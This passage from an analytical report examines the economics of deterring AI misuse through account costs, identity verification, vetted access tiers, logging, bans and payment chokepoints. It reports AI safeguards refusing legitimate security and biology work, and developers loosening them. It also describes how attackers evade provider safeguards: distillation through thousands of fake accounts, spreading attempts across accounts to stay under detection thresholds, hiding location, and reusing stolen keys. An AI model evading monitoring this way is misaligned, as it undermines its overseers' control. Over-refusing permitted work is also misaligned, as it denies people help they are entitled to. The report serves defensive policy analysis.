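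Anthropic responded partly by strengthening verification for the types of account that distillers most often exploited, such as those for education, security research and start-ups. It also looks for patterns across accounts, since similar questions from a thousand accounts may stand out even when each account stays below its cap.

### Which misuse becomes unprofitable

Putting the measures into the same unit shows how little most of them add to an attempt:

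| Measure | Added cost per attempt |
|---|---|
| 43-second computing puzzle, at 2004 costs | 0.05 cents |
| CAPTCHA on every attempt, at common 2010 prices | 0.1 to 0.2 cents |
| 50-cent account that lasts 500 uses | 0.1 cents |
| 50-cent account that lasts five uses | 10 cents |

Any of these amounts would exceed the 0.005 cents that a spammer earned per message in 2004. The fast ban could also make fake social media accounts or websites of generated text unprofitable, because such schemes earn very little from each action. An extra 10 cents would have raised costs by only about 2 percent for the hacker who paid $4.17 per target in autumn 2026. The extra cost would not apply to an attacker who runs an open-weight model, which needs no account.

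These measures are also weak against someone who needs only a few good answers. A person seeking help with one extortion letter, or with a weapon, can stay under any usage cap that ordinary customers would accept. Of the measures here, only a refusal can stop the first attempt, and its usefulness depends on how well it holds up against someone willing to spend time trying to get around it.

How much honest users pay depends on whether a measure keeps charging everyone or only the people it catches. Suppose a service has a million honest customers who each use it 100 times a month. Charging 10 cents per use would cost them $10 million a month. Charging 50 cents per account and quickly banning abusers would cost them $500,000 once, but some would be banned by mistake. If the provider wrongly banned one in 1,000, then 1,000 customers would lose access, and a business that had built its product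 on the model could lose far more than the account fee.

Mistakes are likely to affect the heaviest honest users, as Laurie and Clayton found with email, because a busy customer's volume can look like an attacker's. A provider can reduce that harm by setting a low cap for new accounts and raising it for customers who show they need more. Selling pseudoephedrine only by prescription worked similarly, since the law set no limit on how much a doctor could prescribe.

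## Checking who the user is

An attacker whose account is banned can open another, so a ban sets them back only by the money and effort a new account takes. Verification makes a new account harder to get by requiring a phone number, payment card or passport as well as an email address. It also makes bans last, provided the provider won't accept the same number or passport again. And it lets the provider trace logged use to a person instead of an invented name.

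The risk of being traced can deter an attacker more than the price of an account. If verification raised an attacker's chance of losing $50,000 from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 per attempt, the expected penalty would rise from 50 cents to $5 per attempt, which is more than most phone-verified accounts cost. But verification raises that chance only if the attacker uses their own identity.

### What each level costs

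| What the provider checks | Cost to an honest user | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Almost nothing | Less than a cent |
| Phone number | A minute or two, and some privacy | Usually cents, but several dollars in some countries |
| Payment card | Little for a paying customer, but people without a card can't pass | A prepaid or stolen card, or a link to the attacker's own bank |
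| Identity document | A photo of the document, often a selfie, and more privacy | A forged, stolen or rented identity, or exposure of the attacker's own |
| Vetted organisation | Paperwork, security rules and a wait of days or weeks | A convincing front company, or a place inside a real one |

The levels differ most in how easily an attacker can pass the check a second time. Anyone can create email addresses almost without limit. Phone numbers are scarcer, and Google's *Verify your account* says the company limits how many accounts each number can create. An honest user whose number has reached the limit has to borrow another from a friend or relative. Most people have only one legal identity, so an identity document is the first level at which a provider can ban a person rather than just an account.

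Checking users also costs the provider money. Twilio, which runs phone checks for other companies, charges 5 cents per successful check plus 0.83 cents per text message in the United States, or about $58,000 for a million new users. Reviewing an organisation takes staff time, which is a reason to reserve it for access to the most dangerous capabilities.

### Cheque fraud and phone cloning

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no evidence of displacement to a range of other crimes open to the offenders. A forged cheque earns the forger nothing until somebody accepts it, and identification makes that step riskier. The Center gives no figures, so the case is better evidence that such procedures can work than of how large their effect is.

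In the American case, thieves cloned mobile phones by copying the identity of a customer's phone, so the phone company charged the customer for the thief's calls. Cloning cost as much as $800 million in 1996, its peak year. Phone companies then changed their systems to authenticate phones, checking that each phone was the one it appeared to be. Clarke reports that the changes eliminated cloning and that there was no evidence that criminals shifted to the second most common fraud, subscribing under a false identity. That fraud may have been less attractive because each subscription needed its own application.

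For an AI provider, the nearest equivalent to authenticating phones is making stolen credentials useless. This would have stopped the intruder who used a customer's stolen cloud credentials to run AI models.

Cheque forgery and phone cloning were more favourable to defenders than AI misuse is in one respect. A cheque forger needed someone to accept the cheque, and a phone cloner needed the phone network, but an attacker who can't get an account with one AI company may be able to use another company's model.

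### The market in phone-verified accounts

Sellers of fake accounts publish their prices, so researchers can see what verification costs an attacker. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and studied 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. The phone-verified accounts they bought cost $85 to $500 per thousand, while accounts with two email providers cost $5 to $8 per thousand. The phone check therefore multiplied the price by 10 to 100.

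All the accounts in the first batch worked, but Google disabled 68 percent of them within a month. An attacker who needed accounts to last a month therefore paid about three times the listed price for each one that did.

During the study, the market price fell by 30 to 40 percent. Sellers had started using free internet phone numbers, which removed much of the cost the phone check was supposed to impose. In January, Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to one account each, and the price returned to its earlier level. When Thomas and colleagues bought more accounts in April, the share relying on the most abused carrier had fallen from 80 to 12 percent, but some sellers had moved to internet phone services the researchers had not seen before.

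Blocking every abused carrier would have harmed many honest users. Even at the worst carrier, 41 percent of registrations were legitimate, and at each of the next seven, at least 91 percent were. Thomas and colleagues recommend that companies watch black-market prices for early warning that a defence is failing.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index is newer and covers many more services. It tracks what sellers charge for the text-message code that verifies a new account on more than 500 platforms. Its *Methodology* lists OpenAI among them. The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, and what they add to the cost of each use.

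| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | Added cost over 500 uses | Added cost over 5 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 1 cent | 99 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | 0.6 cents | 65 cents |
| United States | $0.26 | 0.05 cents | 5 cents |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 0.02 cents | 2 cents |
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.02 cents | 1.6 cents |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Comparing countries can't show how much each factor contributes. Britain made "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards for this trade, illegal in April 2025, and the index should show whether British prices rise once the law takes effect.

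List prices understate the cost of a working account when some codes fail. In the researchers' test on American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. Without refunds, a buyer would pay the first seller almost five times the list price for each working account.

Most of these prices are close to the 8.5 to 50 cents that a Google account cost in 2014, although the index covers only the code, not a finished account. So the price of passing a phone check doesn't seem to have collapsed the way the price of AI has.

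### How a higher account price changes the sums

A higher account price gives the provider more time to detect misuse. Suppose an attack makes an average profit of 10 cents per attempt. To remove the profit, the provider has to ban a 26-cent account after two attempts, but can wait until the 49th if the account costs $4.93. If the smart contract scan became cheap enough to earn 93 cents per contract, banning a 26-cent account after one contract would still leave a profit. With $4.93 accounts, a ban after five contracts would be enough.

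However, the attacker chooses which country's number to use. If a provider accepts numbers from everywhere, the attacker can pay close to the lowest price in the table, whatever the rules in Japan. A Facebook or Instagram account registered in one country can be used to influence people in another, and in the Cambridge data a verification for X or Instagram costs about 10 cents on average. WhatsApp and Telegram show the user's phone number, so an influence campaign needs local numbers, and verifications cost $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by 15 percent for WhatsApp and 12 percent for Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

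National laws have the same weakness. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers stopped offering Russian verifications in September 2025 but kept selling verifications for other countries. An AI provider could require a stronger check from customers whose numbers come from the countries where verifications are cheapest, but this would burden honest customers there.

### Vetted access to the strongest AI models

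By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting much of their models' ability to help with hacking and biology to users they had vetted. Anthropic offers one model under two names. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, for vetted security professionals and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for security work:

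| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of power grids and other critical systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

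Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A small testing firm without recognised industry credentials can apply for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference. An attacker could set up a front company to meet these conditions, but would have to wait a year and recruit at least two certified testers, or produce convincing forgeries.

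OpenAI's Daybreak programme accepts individuals and organisations into its Blue tier, for defensive work, but only organisations can apply for its Red tier, for advanced testing. Red members get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general model, while Blue members have the same safeguards as the public. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires further approval. Members may not resell their access or build it into products for outside customers.

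Vetted users can get far more help than the public. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using requests for advanced hacking work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95.0 percent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is based on, completed 1.5 percent with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent for Blue members. Much therefore depends on the vetting, but the test did not measure how many attackers the vetting keeps out.

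Both companies also try to prevent the theft of vetted accounts. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since September 2026. From 15 December, Anthropic will require even users in its lowest tier to use login methods that resist phishing and to stop using long-lived access keys, which a thief could copy and use elsewhere.

Biology has separate programmes, and approval for security work doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because harmful and beneficial requests can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. After an update in August 2026, the system redirected about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a less capable model, but virology, toxicology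 and molecular design remained restricted. Scientists who need help in those fields can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

OpenAI offers its equivalent only to organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation must also name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These rules matter because a genuine laboratory can employ someone who intends harm.

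### Objections to identity checks

Identity checks require honest users to give up privacy. In *OpenAI now requires ID verification and won't refund API credits*, a customer posting as retube described paying in advance for OpenAI's service and then learning that it required customers to give personal data to an outside company. OpenAI refused a refund, and retube decided to move to the Chinese provider DeepSeek. Phone checks raise a similar problem when they block disposable numbers. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of 17,141 free disposable numbers, notes that people use them to protect their privacy as well as to commit fraud.

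A provider can reduce this burden by checking only the users who want its riskiest capabilities. According to retube, an older OpenAI model still seemed to work without verification, and Anthropic's public models can review code and fix known flaws for anyone. Selective checking doesn't help people who need the strongest capabilities but have good reason to stay anonymous, such as a researcher investigating their own government's spyware.

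Other people are willing to identify themselves but still can't qualify. In October 2026, Anthropic listed possible reasons for refusing an organisation, including a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share access. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only some American organisations could use it. Applicants can try again after seven days with better evidence, but that will not help a hospital refused because of the country it is in.

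Attackers can also forge or rent an identity. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and purpose. Anthropic noticed a pattern in their use, which suggests that a check at sign-up can't replace later monitoring. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect identification to prevent all misuse and also relies on other safeguards.

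A check that attackers can get around may still raise their costs. Scammers who can't pass phone companies' identity checks pay resellers a premium for verified accounts, according to the trade website Commsrisk. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) supports a proposal by the American telecoms regulator to strengthen such checks. Having to pay a premium could make bulk fraud unprofitable, but it does little to stop a state that can pass the checks by issuing genuine passports and registering genuine companies.

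Security researchers object that safeguards meant to stop attackers also block researchers' work. In August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The companies have responded mainly by vetting users, but also by making their safeguards more precise. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told programmers to expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from its security safeguards, partly because the public model could now look for vulnerabilities.

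Even a two-day review would have been too slow for Hugging Face, which needed help while an attack was under way. Defenders therefore need to apply before an incident, which is easier for a company with a security team than for one that has never considered that it might need help.

### Models that need no account

Verification works only while the provider controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model can ask people to identify themselves before downloading it, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

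Anthropic warns that companies can also use fake accounts to distil a model's capabilities and then release those capabilities in models without adequate safeguards. Phone verification for the 24,000 accounts in the campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would have cost $2,400 at 10 cents each, or about $118,000 at Japanese prices, which is still small for an AI company. Checking organisations would be a greater obstacle, because the distiller would need thousands of plausible ones.

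Even when vetting works, its protection may be temporary. Epoch AI found that open-weight models are generally a year or less behind the frontier. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, vetting would keep a new capability from most attackers for months, and approved defenders could use it during that time to find and fix flaws.

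## Logging use and acting on what it shows

Verification can tie logged use to a person, but the logs deter nobody until the provider acts on them and offenders hear about it. The full sequence has five steps:

1. The provider records prompts, answers and account details.
2. Software or a member of staff notices use that looks like misuse.
3. An investigator links that use to other accounts and, if possible, to a person or group.
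4. The provider bans the accounts, and may give its evidence to police or other companies.
5. Potential offenders learn that this happens.

Anthropic's investigators work in much the same order. According to the company's *Threat Intelligence*, they get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, and identify who is responsible where the evidence allows. The company then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its safeguards.

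A weak step limits what the others can achieve. Suppose a provider logs everything, notices half of all misuse campaigns and identifies the people behind a fifth of the campaigns it notices. If the police act on one identification in ten, an offender has a 1 percent chance of facing police action. More detailed logs wouldn't change that unless they helped with one of the later steps.

### How small chances of detection add up

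More attempts raise both the attacker's chance of at least one success and the provider's chance of at least one detection, and the same formula gives both. If the provider detects one attempt in 1,000, someone who needs only five answers has a 0.5 percent chance of being noticed. For someone who makes 5,000 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3 percent. At this rate, the hacker whose agents attacked more than 1,200 websites in autumn 2026 would have had about a 70 percent chance of being detected.

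Detection may still come late. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of being detected, the first detection comes on average at the thousandth attempt. That hacker's agents broke into about one website in 12, so they would have breached roughly 80 companies by then.

The formula assumes that detections are independent, so missing one attempt makes the provider no more likely to miss the next. But a detector that doesn't recognise a method may miss every attempt that uses it. If there is a 10 percent chance of this, the chance of catching a 5,000-attempt campaign falls from 99.3 to about 89 percent, and more attempts can't raise it above 90 percent.

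The provider also has to link the attempts. Suppose an attacker spreads 5,000 attempts evenly over 1,000 accounts. The chance of at least one detection is still 99.3 percent, but each account has only a 0.5 percent chance of being detected. On average, the provider would find about five accounts, and banning them would leave about 995. If an investigator can link one detected account to the other 999, the provider can end the campaign after a single detection.

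Spreading use out can also make each attempt harder to detect, because some misuse looks suspicious only in bulk. If the chance of detecting each attempt fell from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the chance of detecting at least one of 5,000 attempts would drop to about 5 percent.

Linking accounts is possible even on a large scale. Anthropic connected the thousands of fraudulent accounts behind the DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns, but only after millions of exchanges.

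### Certainty and severity of punishment

In the profit formula, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but research on deterrence suggests that offenders don't treat the two alike. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in 2013, and in *Deterrence* he restates his conclusion that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Even very harsh punishment does little to deter offenders who think they will probably get away with it, according to the US National Institute of Justice's summary of the 2013 review.

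Several of the studies that Nagin finds convincing tested harsher penalties. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. Offending in Florida did not fall detectably when people turned 18 and faced adult courts. California's "three strikes" law was associated with arrest rates about 20 percent lower among people with two strikes, but the cost of imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit.

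A short but near-certain penalty worked better. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a brief jail term was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin concludes from this that being caught must have unpleasant consequences, but they need not be severe.

An account ban often fails that condition. If a provider banned every misused account and a replacement cost 26 cents, the penalty would be certain but only 26 cents. To deter misuse, a ban has to take away something harder to replace, such as a verified identity.

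A small rise in perceived risk may also have no effect. In another study that Nagin reviews, young American men rated their chance of being jailed for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached the age of criminal majority, but there was no convincing evidence that they changed their behaviour.

Security cameras are a closer analogy to logging than prison sentences are, because a camera only records unless somebody watches. A 2019 meta-analysis of closed-circuit television (CCTV) by Piza and colleagues found a modest but statistically significant fall in crime, with the largest and most consistent effects in car parks. Schemes that staff actively monitored had larger effects than passive ones, as did schemes that combined cameras with several other measures. This supports spending on people who read the logs. But the car park results may not carry over to logging, because a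 car park is small and has few exits, and someone committing a crime there can usually see the camera.

### Warning banners on attacked computers

The experiments closest to AI logging tested whether a warning changes what intruders do inside a computer. Researchers set up "honeypots", computers that exist only to attract hackers, and showed some intruders a warning banner after they broke in.

Maimon, Sobesto, Cukier and a fourth colleague published the first two experiments in 2014 in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*. The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. The effect was weaker on computers with fast connections that intruders attacked repeatedly, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*. Intruders may value such computers more and so be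 more willing to ignore the warning.

Later trials looked at what intruders typed. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, found that a banner made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits, and called this "modest support" for deterrence. In 2017, Testa, Maimon and colleagues found that a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders moved around the system or changed file permissions.

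| Experiment | Size | Effect of the banner |
|---|---|---|
| Maimon and colleagues, first | 86 computers, 1,058 intrusions | Shorter intrusions, but not fewer |
| Maimon and colleagues, second | 502 computers, 3,768 intrusions | Shorter intrusions, but not fewer |
| Wilson and colleagues | 300 internet addresses | Commands less likely in longer first intrusions |
| Testa and colleagues | 300 internet addresses, 16 conditions | No significant effect on the commands measured |

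Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, takes the last result to show that the banner did not deter intruders, particularly those who had gained administrative privileges. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, rates warning banners "Ineffective".

The later trials measured something else, so they did not overturn the finding on duration. But an intruder who leaves sooner may still have taken what they came for. The experiments also tested only the last of the five steps. Intruders read a threat without seeing anyone carry it out, so we can infer little from the results about how they would respond if arrests regularly followed.

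An on-screen warning costs an AI provider almost nothing and might persuade a hesitant user to stop. It would probably do less against an automated campaign, because there may be no one there to read it.

### What developers' threat reports show

AI companies publish reports on misuse they have stopped. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The total number of bans was higher, because the analysis included only those with enough detail to study. Readers can't tell from the number of bans whether misuse is growing, because either more misuse or better detection would increase it.

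Some bans came after serious harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached systems at an airline holding tens of millions of passengers' records. One of their intrusions went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so a review the next morning would not have stopped it.

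The same group stole access keys for AI models from its victims. One attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Logs of such use lead first to the key's owner, so banning that account punishes another victim.

Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how much harm usually occurs before a ban. Other operations achieved little. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, found no evidence that a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own posts.

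The first sign of misuse may come from outside the provider's logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger effort to promote a supposed think tank in Israel. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the organization publicly rejected the findings.

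Some actors return after being banned. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a case headed "Recidivist Influence Activity". In the October edition, OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The actor may have switched to Anthropic after the ban or used both companies' models all along. OpenAI made the connection from details that Anthropic had published, which is a practical reason for companies to share their findings. Such reports can't be used to calculate a return rate, because a company can count only the returning actors it recognises.

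### OpenAI's October 2026 case

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations, one run from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators hid their location because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

The operators of one influence campaign mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's logs therefore contained the operators' own description of a campaign that took place mostly outside ChatGPT. The reports described a front research centre in Latin America and a fake official email telling schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. It also found that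 the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so even a complete log of their work was not a reliable account of its impact.

Both operations had reached real audiences before OpenAI reported the bans. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the false claims prompted official denials. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention.

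Those dates show 15 months of publishing, but not how long OpenAI took to notice. They are also too recent to show whether the operators came back.

Losing ChatGPT probably did not severely weaken either campaign. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the Russian front had published more than 60 articles. Its local employees, who did not know whom they worked for, seem to have produced most of its original content. OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

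Public exposure may have hurt the operators more than the bans did. Once an invented journalist has a year of published articles, the operators can keep using that record to place new ones, but editors who read the report will stop accepting that journalist's work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that one persona's accounts on X and Instagram appeared to be suspended. The operators can invent new names, but they will have to build a new record for each.

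### Deterrence and disruption

Disruption stops misuse that is already under way, whereas deterrence prevents attempts because people fear the consequences. Developers' reports are mostly evidence of disruption, because successful deterrence would leave no account to ban.

Nagin similarly distinguishes deterring people from imprisoning them, which prevents crimes only while they are locked up. A ban restrains its target much less than prison does, because the person can open another account or use another model. A ban can still be worthwhile if it interrupts a campaign before the next theft, or if replacing the accounts costs more than the attacker expects to earn.

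Deterrence is hardest when the authorities can't identify or arrest the offender. OpenAI shared information on both October cases with the authorities, but could not identify who ran the Iranian operation and found only possible links between the Russian one and Politology, a known influence network. Even identifying the operators might not lead to an arrest if their government employs or protects them. The remaining consequences are exposure, lost accounts and wasted preparation. These may matter to a contractor who has to show a client results, but less to an intelligence service that can pay to start again.

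Ordinary criminals within reach of the police have more to lose, but the risk can deter them only if they know about it. Threat reports are written for officials and security staff, so a teenager considering a first fraud is unlikely to read one. Police have tried to reach such people directly, for example by showing adverts to people searching for attack-for-hire services. An AI provider could similarly warn users whose requests look suspicious, and could publicise convictions without revealing how it detected the misuse.

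### False alarms

A small chance of a false flag on each use also adds up for honest customers. Suppose a detector flags one honest use in 10,000 and one misuse in 1,000. The table shows the results for customers who each make 5,000 uses.

| Rule for a ban | Honest customers banned | Misusers banned |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 39% | 99.3% |
| Three flags | 1.4% | 88% |

Waiting for three flags spares most honest customers but gives misusers more time. If 100,000 honest customers and 100 misusers use the service this heavily, the three-flag rule would still ban about 1,400 honest customers and 88 misusers, so about 94 percent of the bans would be mistakes.

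A provider can avoid many of those mistakes by having a person review an account after its third flag. Reviewing the roughly 1,500 cases at half an hour each would take about 750 hours. Temporarily limiting each account would reduce the harm while it awaits review, and a quick appeal would help customers whom the reviewer misjudges.

### Privacy

Logs that help catch attackers also contain honest users' questions, which may concern their health, their employer or their government. Governments may also request the logs, and Anthropic publishes reports on government requests for data every six months. Someone who breaks into the provider's systems could steal the logs too.

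Deleting records quickly limits that exposure but makes slow campaigns harder to trace. A provider that kept logs for only 30 days could have caught the Iranian operators' latest work but could not have traced the preceding 14 months in its own records. Keeping everything for years would solve that problem but prolong the exposure of users who had done nothing wrong.

A compromise is to have software screen all use, let staff read only what it flags, and keep flagged conversations longer than the rest. Payment and connection records may be enough to link accounts without the text of every conversation, although they can also identify honest users. The provider would still lose some evidence, because it may delete a conversation that looks harmless before discovering the campaign it belonged to.

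## Cutting what a successful attack pays

A defender can also reduce what the attacker gains from success, for example by closing the account that receives the money. The table uses the profit formula to compare raising the cost of each attempt by 50 cents with halving the reward, for a hypothetical fraud that pays $1,000.

| Attacker's model | Per-use cost | Success rate | Profit per attempt | Profit with friction | Profit with half the reward |
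|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50 cents | 1 in 1,000 | 50 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Cheaper | 5 cents | 1 in 1,000 | 95 cents | 45 cents | 45 cents |
| Cheaper and better | 5 cents | 1 in 100 | $9.95 | $9.45 | $4.95 |

If attempts get cheaper but don't succeed more often, halving the reward and adding the friction each still reduce the attacker's profit by 50 cents per attempt. If the model also makes attempts succeed more often, halving the reward reduces profit by $5 per attempt, while the friction still reduces it by 50 cents. Cutting the reward also works against an attacker who runs an open-weight model.

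However, neither measure makes the cheaper attacks unprofitable. When attempts are free, any remaining reward is profit, and an attacker with enough potential victims can make up for a halved reward by trying twice as many. Attacks are unprofitable whatever the price of an attempt only when collecting a payoff costs at least as much as the payoff. That can happen because collecting money often requires something AI can't generate, such as a bank's willingness to handle the payments. Spam is a good test because spammers could send messages for almost nothing long before AI, and they made money even though very few messages led to a sale.

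### Tracing spam to its banks

By 2010, most spammers worked on commission for "affiliate programs", businesses that ran online shops, took payments and arranged deliveries. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace.

The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam. Their software visited the advertised sites and grouped pages with similar content, which let them match shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software to 45 affiliate programs. They then tried to place 120 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. The card issuer's records for the 76 authorised payments showed which bank had acted for the seller.

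| Resource | Concentration | Replacement cost at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains | Under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% | As little as $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | Set-up fees and a wait of days or weeks |

The bank figure assumes that all of a program's sites used the same bank. The researchers confirmed this with only two exceptions. During another four months of orders, many programs changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

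Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks involved. Test purchases could update the list of banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. In practice, trademark owners and card networks targeted individual accounts.

### What happened when the accounts closed

A trademark owner would buy from a suspect shop, identify the account that took the payment and complain to the card network. The network then warned the seller's bank, which had to contest the complaint, stop the sales or face escalating fines, according to Krebs on Security (2012).

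For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs over two years and completed 429 of 676 attempted orders. In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened to the researchers' later orders after a seller stopped using an account.

| Goods | Complaint? | Accounts | Payment at the same bank | Payment at a different bank | No later order succeeded |
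|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | No | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software | Yes | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| Medicines | No | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines | Yes | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |

Complaints drove both software sellers and pharmacies away from their banks. Software sellers were then about twice as likely to stop taking payments, although that comparison includes only 16 accounts with complaints. Pharmacies usually found another bank.

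McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One software manufacturer pursued every program selling counterfeit software and every new account that the programs opened. Within weeks, a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programs had closed, though two kept their banks by dropping the manufacturer's products. A Latvian bank that several programs used also had an unrelated crisis at about the same time, so the manufacturer's complaints may not explain all of the disruption.

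Even sellers who found another bank lost money by switching. Banks that accept risky customers commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a seller who loses the account will probably forfeit that money, which in many cases exceeds $1 million. In a presentation on the spam trade, Savage (2013) gives a profit margin of 16.3 percent. At that margin, losing the holdback would take about 60 percent of the profit from the months it covers.

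Pharmacies' efforts to keep their accounts were expensive too. Some began demanding identity documents to keep out investigators, and one affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions that customers might not recognise. The share of pharmacy payments labelled with the correct type of business fell from almost 90 percent in 2010 to about 30 percent by mid-2012, and the mislabelling exposed sellers to large penalties. Programs that tried other payment methods, including Bitcoin, had little success.

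Investigators also had to work harder to find the accounts, because by 2016 rogue payment processors had built systems to filter out test purchases, according to McCoy (2016).

AI can write the spam, but the seller still needs a way to take payment, and defenders can try to cut that off. This approach would do less against someone who drains a smart contract, because the cryptocurrency goes straight to the attacker. Defenders would have to intervene later, when the attacker tries to exchange it for ordinary money.

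### Faster repair as a cut to the reward

Some attacks bring the attacker a steady benefit each day until access ends, so halving the time to repair halves the total reward. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks. If the owner had cancelled the key after a day, that time would have been about 95 percent shorter.

Faster repair achieves much less when the attacker can take everything within hours, as ShinyHunters did in one intrusion. Fixing a flaw before anyone exploits it instead lowers the attack's chance of success, as delay did in tests of the A1 agent.

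Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, compare spending on finding flaws with spending on repair after a break-in. A Stackelberg game is one in which one side moves first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses how fast to find flaws (m) and how fast to end a compromise (μ). The attacker sees both choices and decides how much effort to spend searching for a flaw. When an attack is worthwhile, the attacker's best response gives:

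chance of compromise = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

expected compromise time = chance of compromise ÷ μ

θ is the attacker's benefit per unit of time, multiplied by how productive the search is and divided by the cost of search effort. If mμ is at least θ, the attacker's best choice is not to search at all. A tenfold fall in the cost of attacking raises θ tenfold. To keep deterring the attacker, a defender who was only just doing so would then have to make both discovery and repair about 3.2 times as fast, or one of them ten times as fast.

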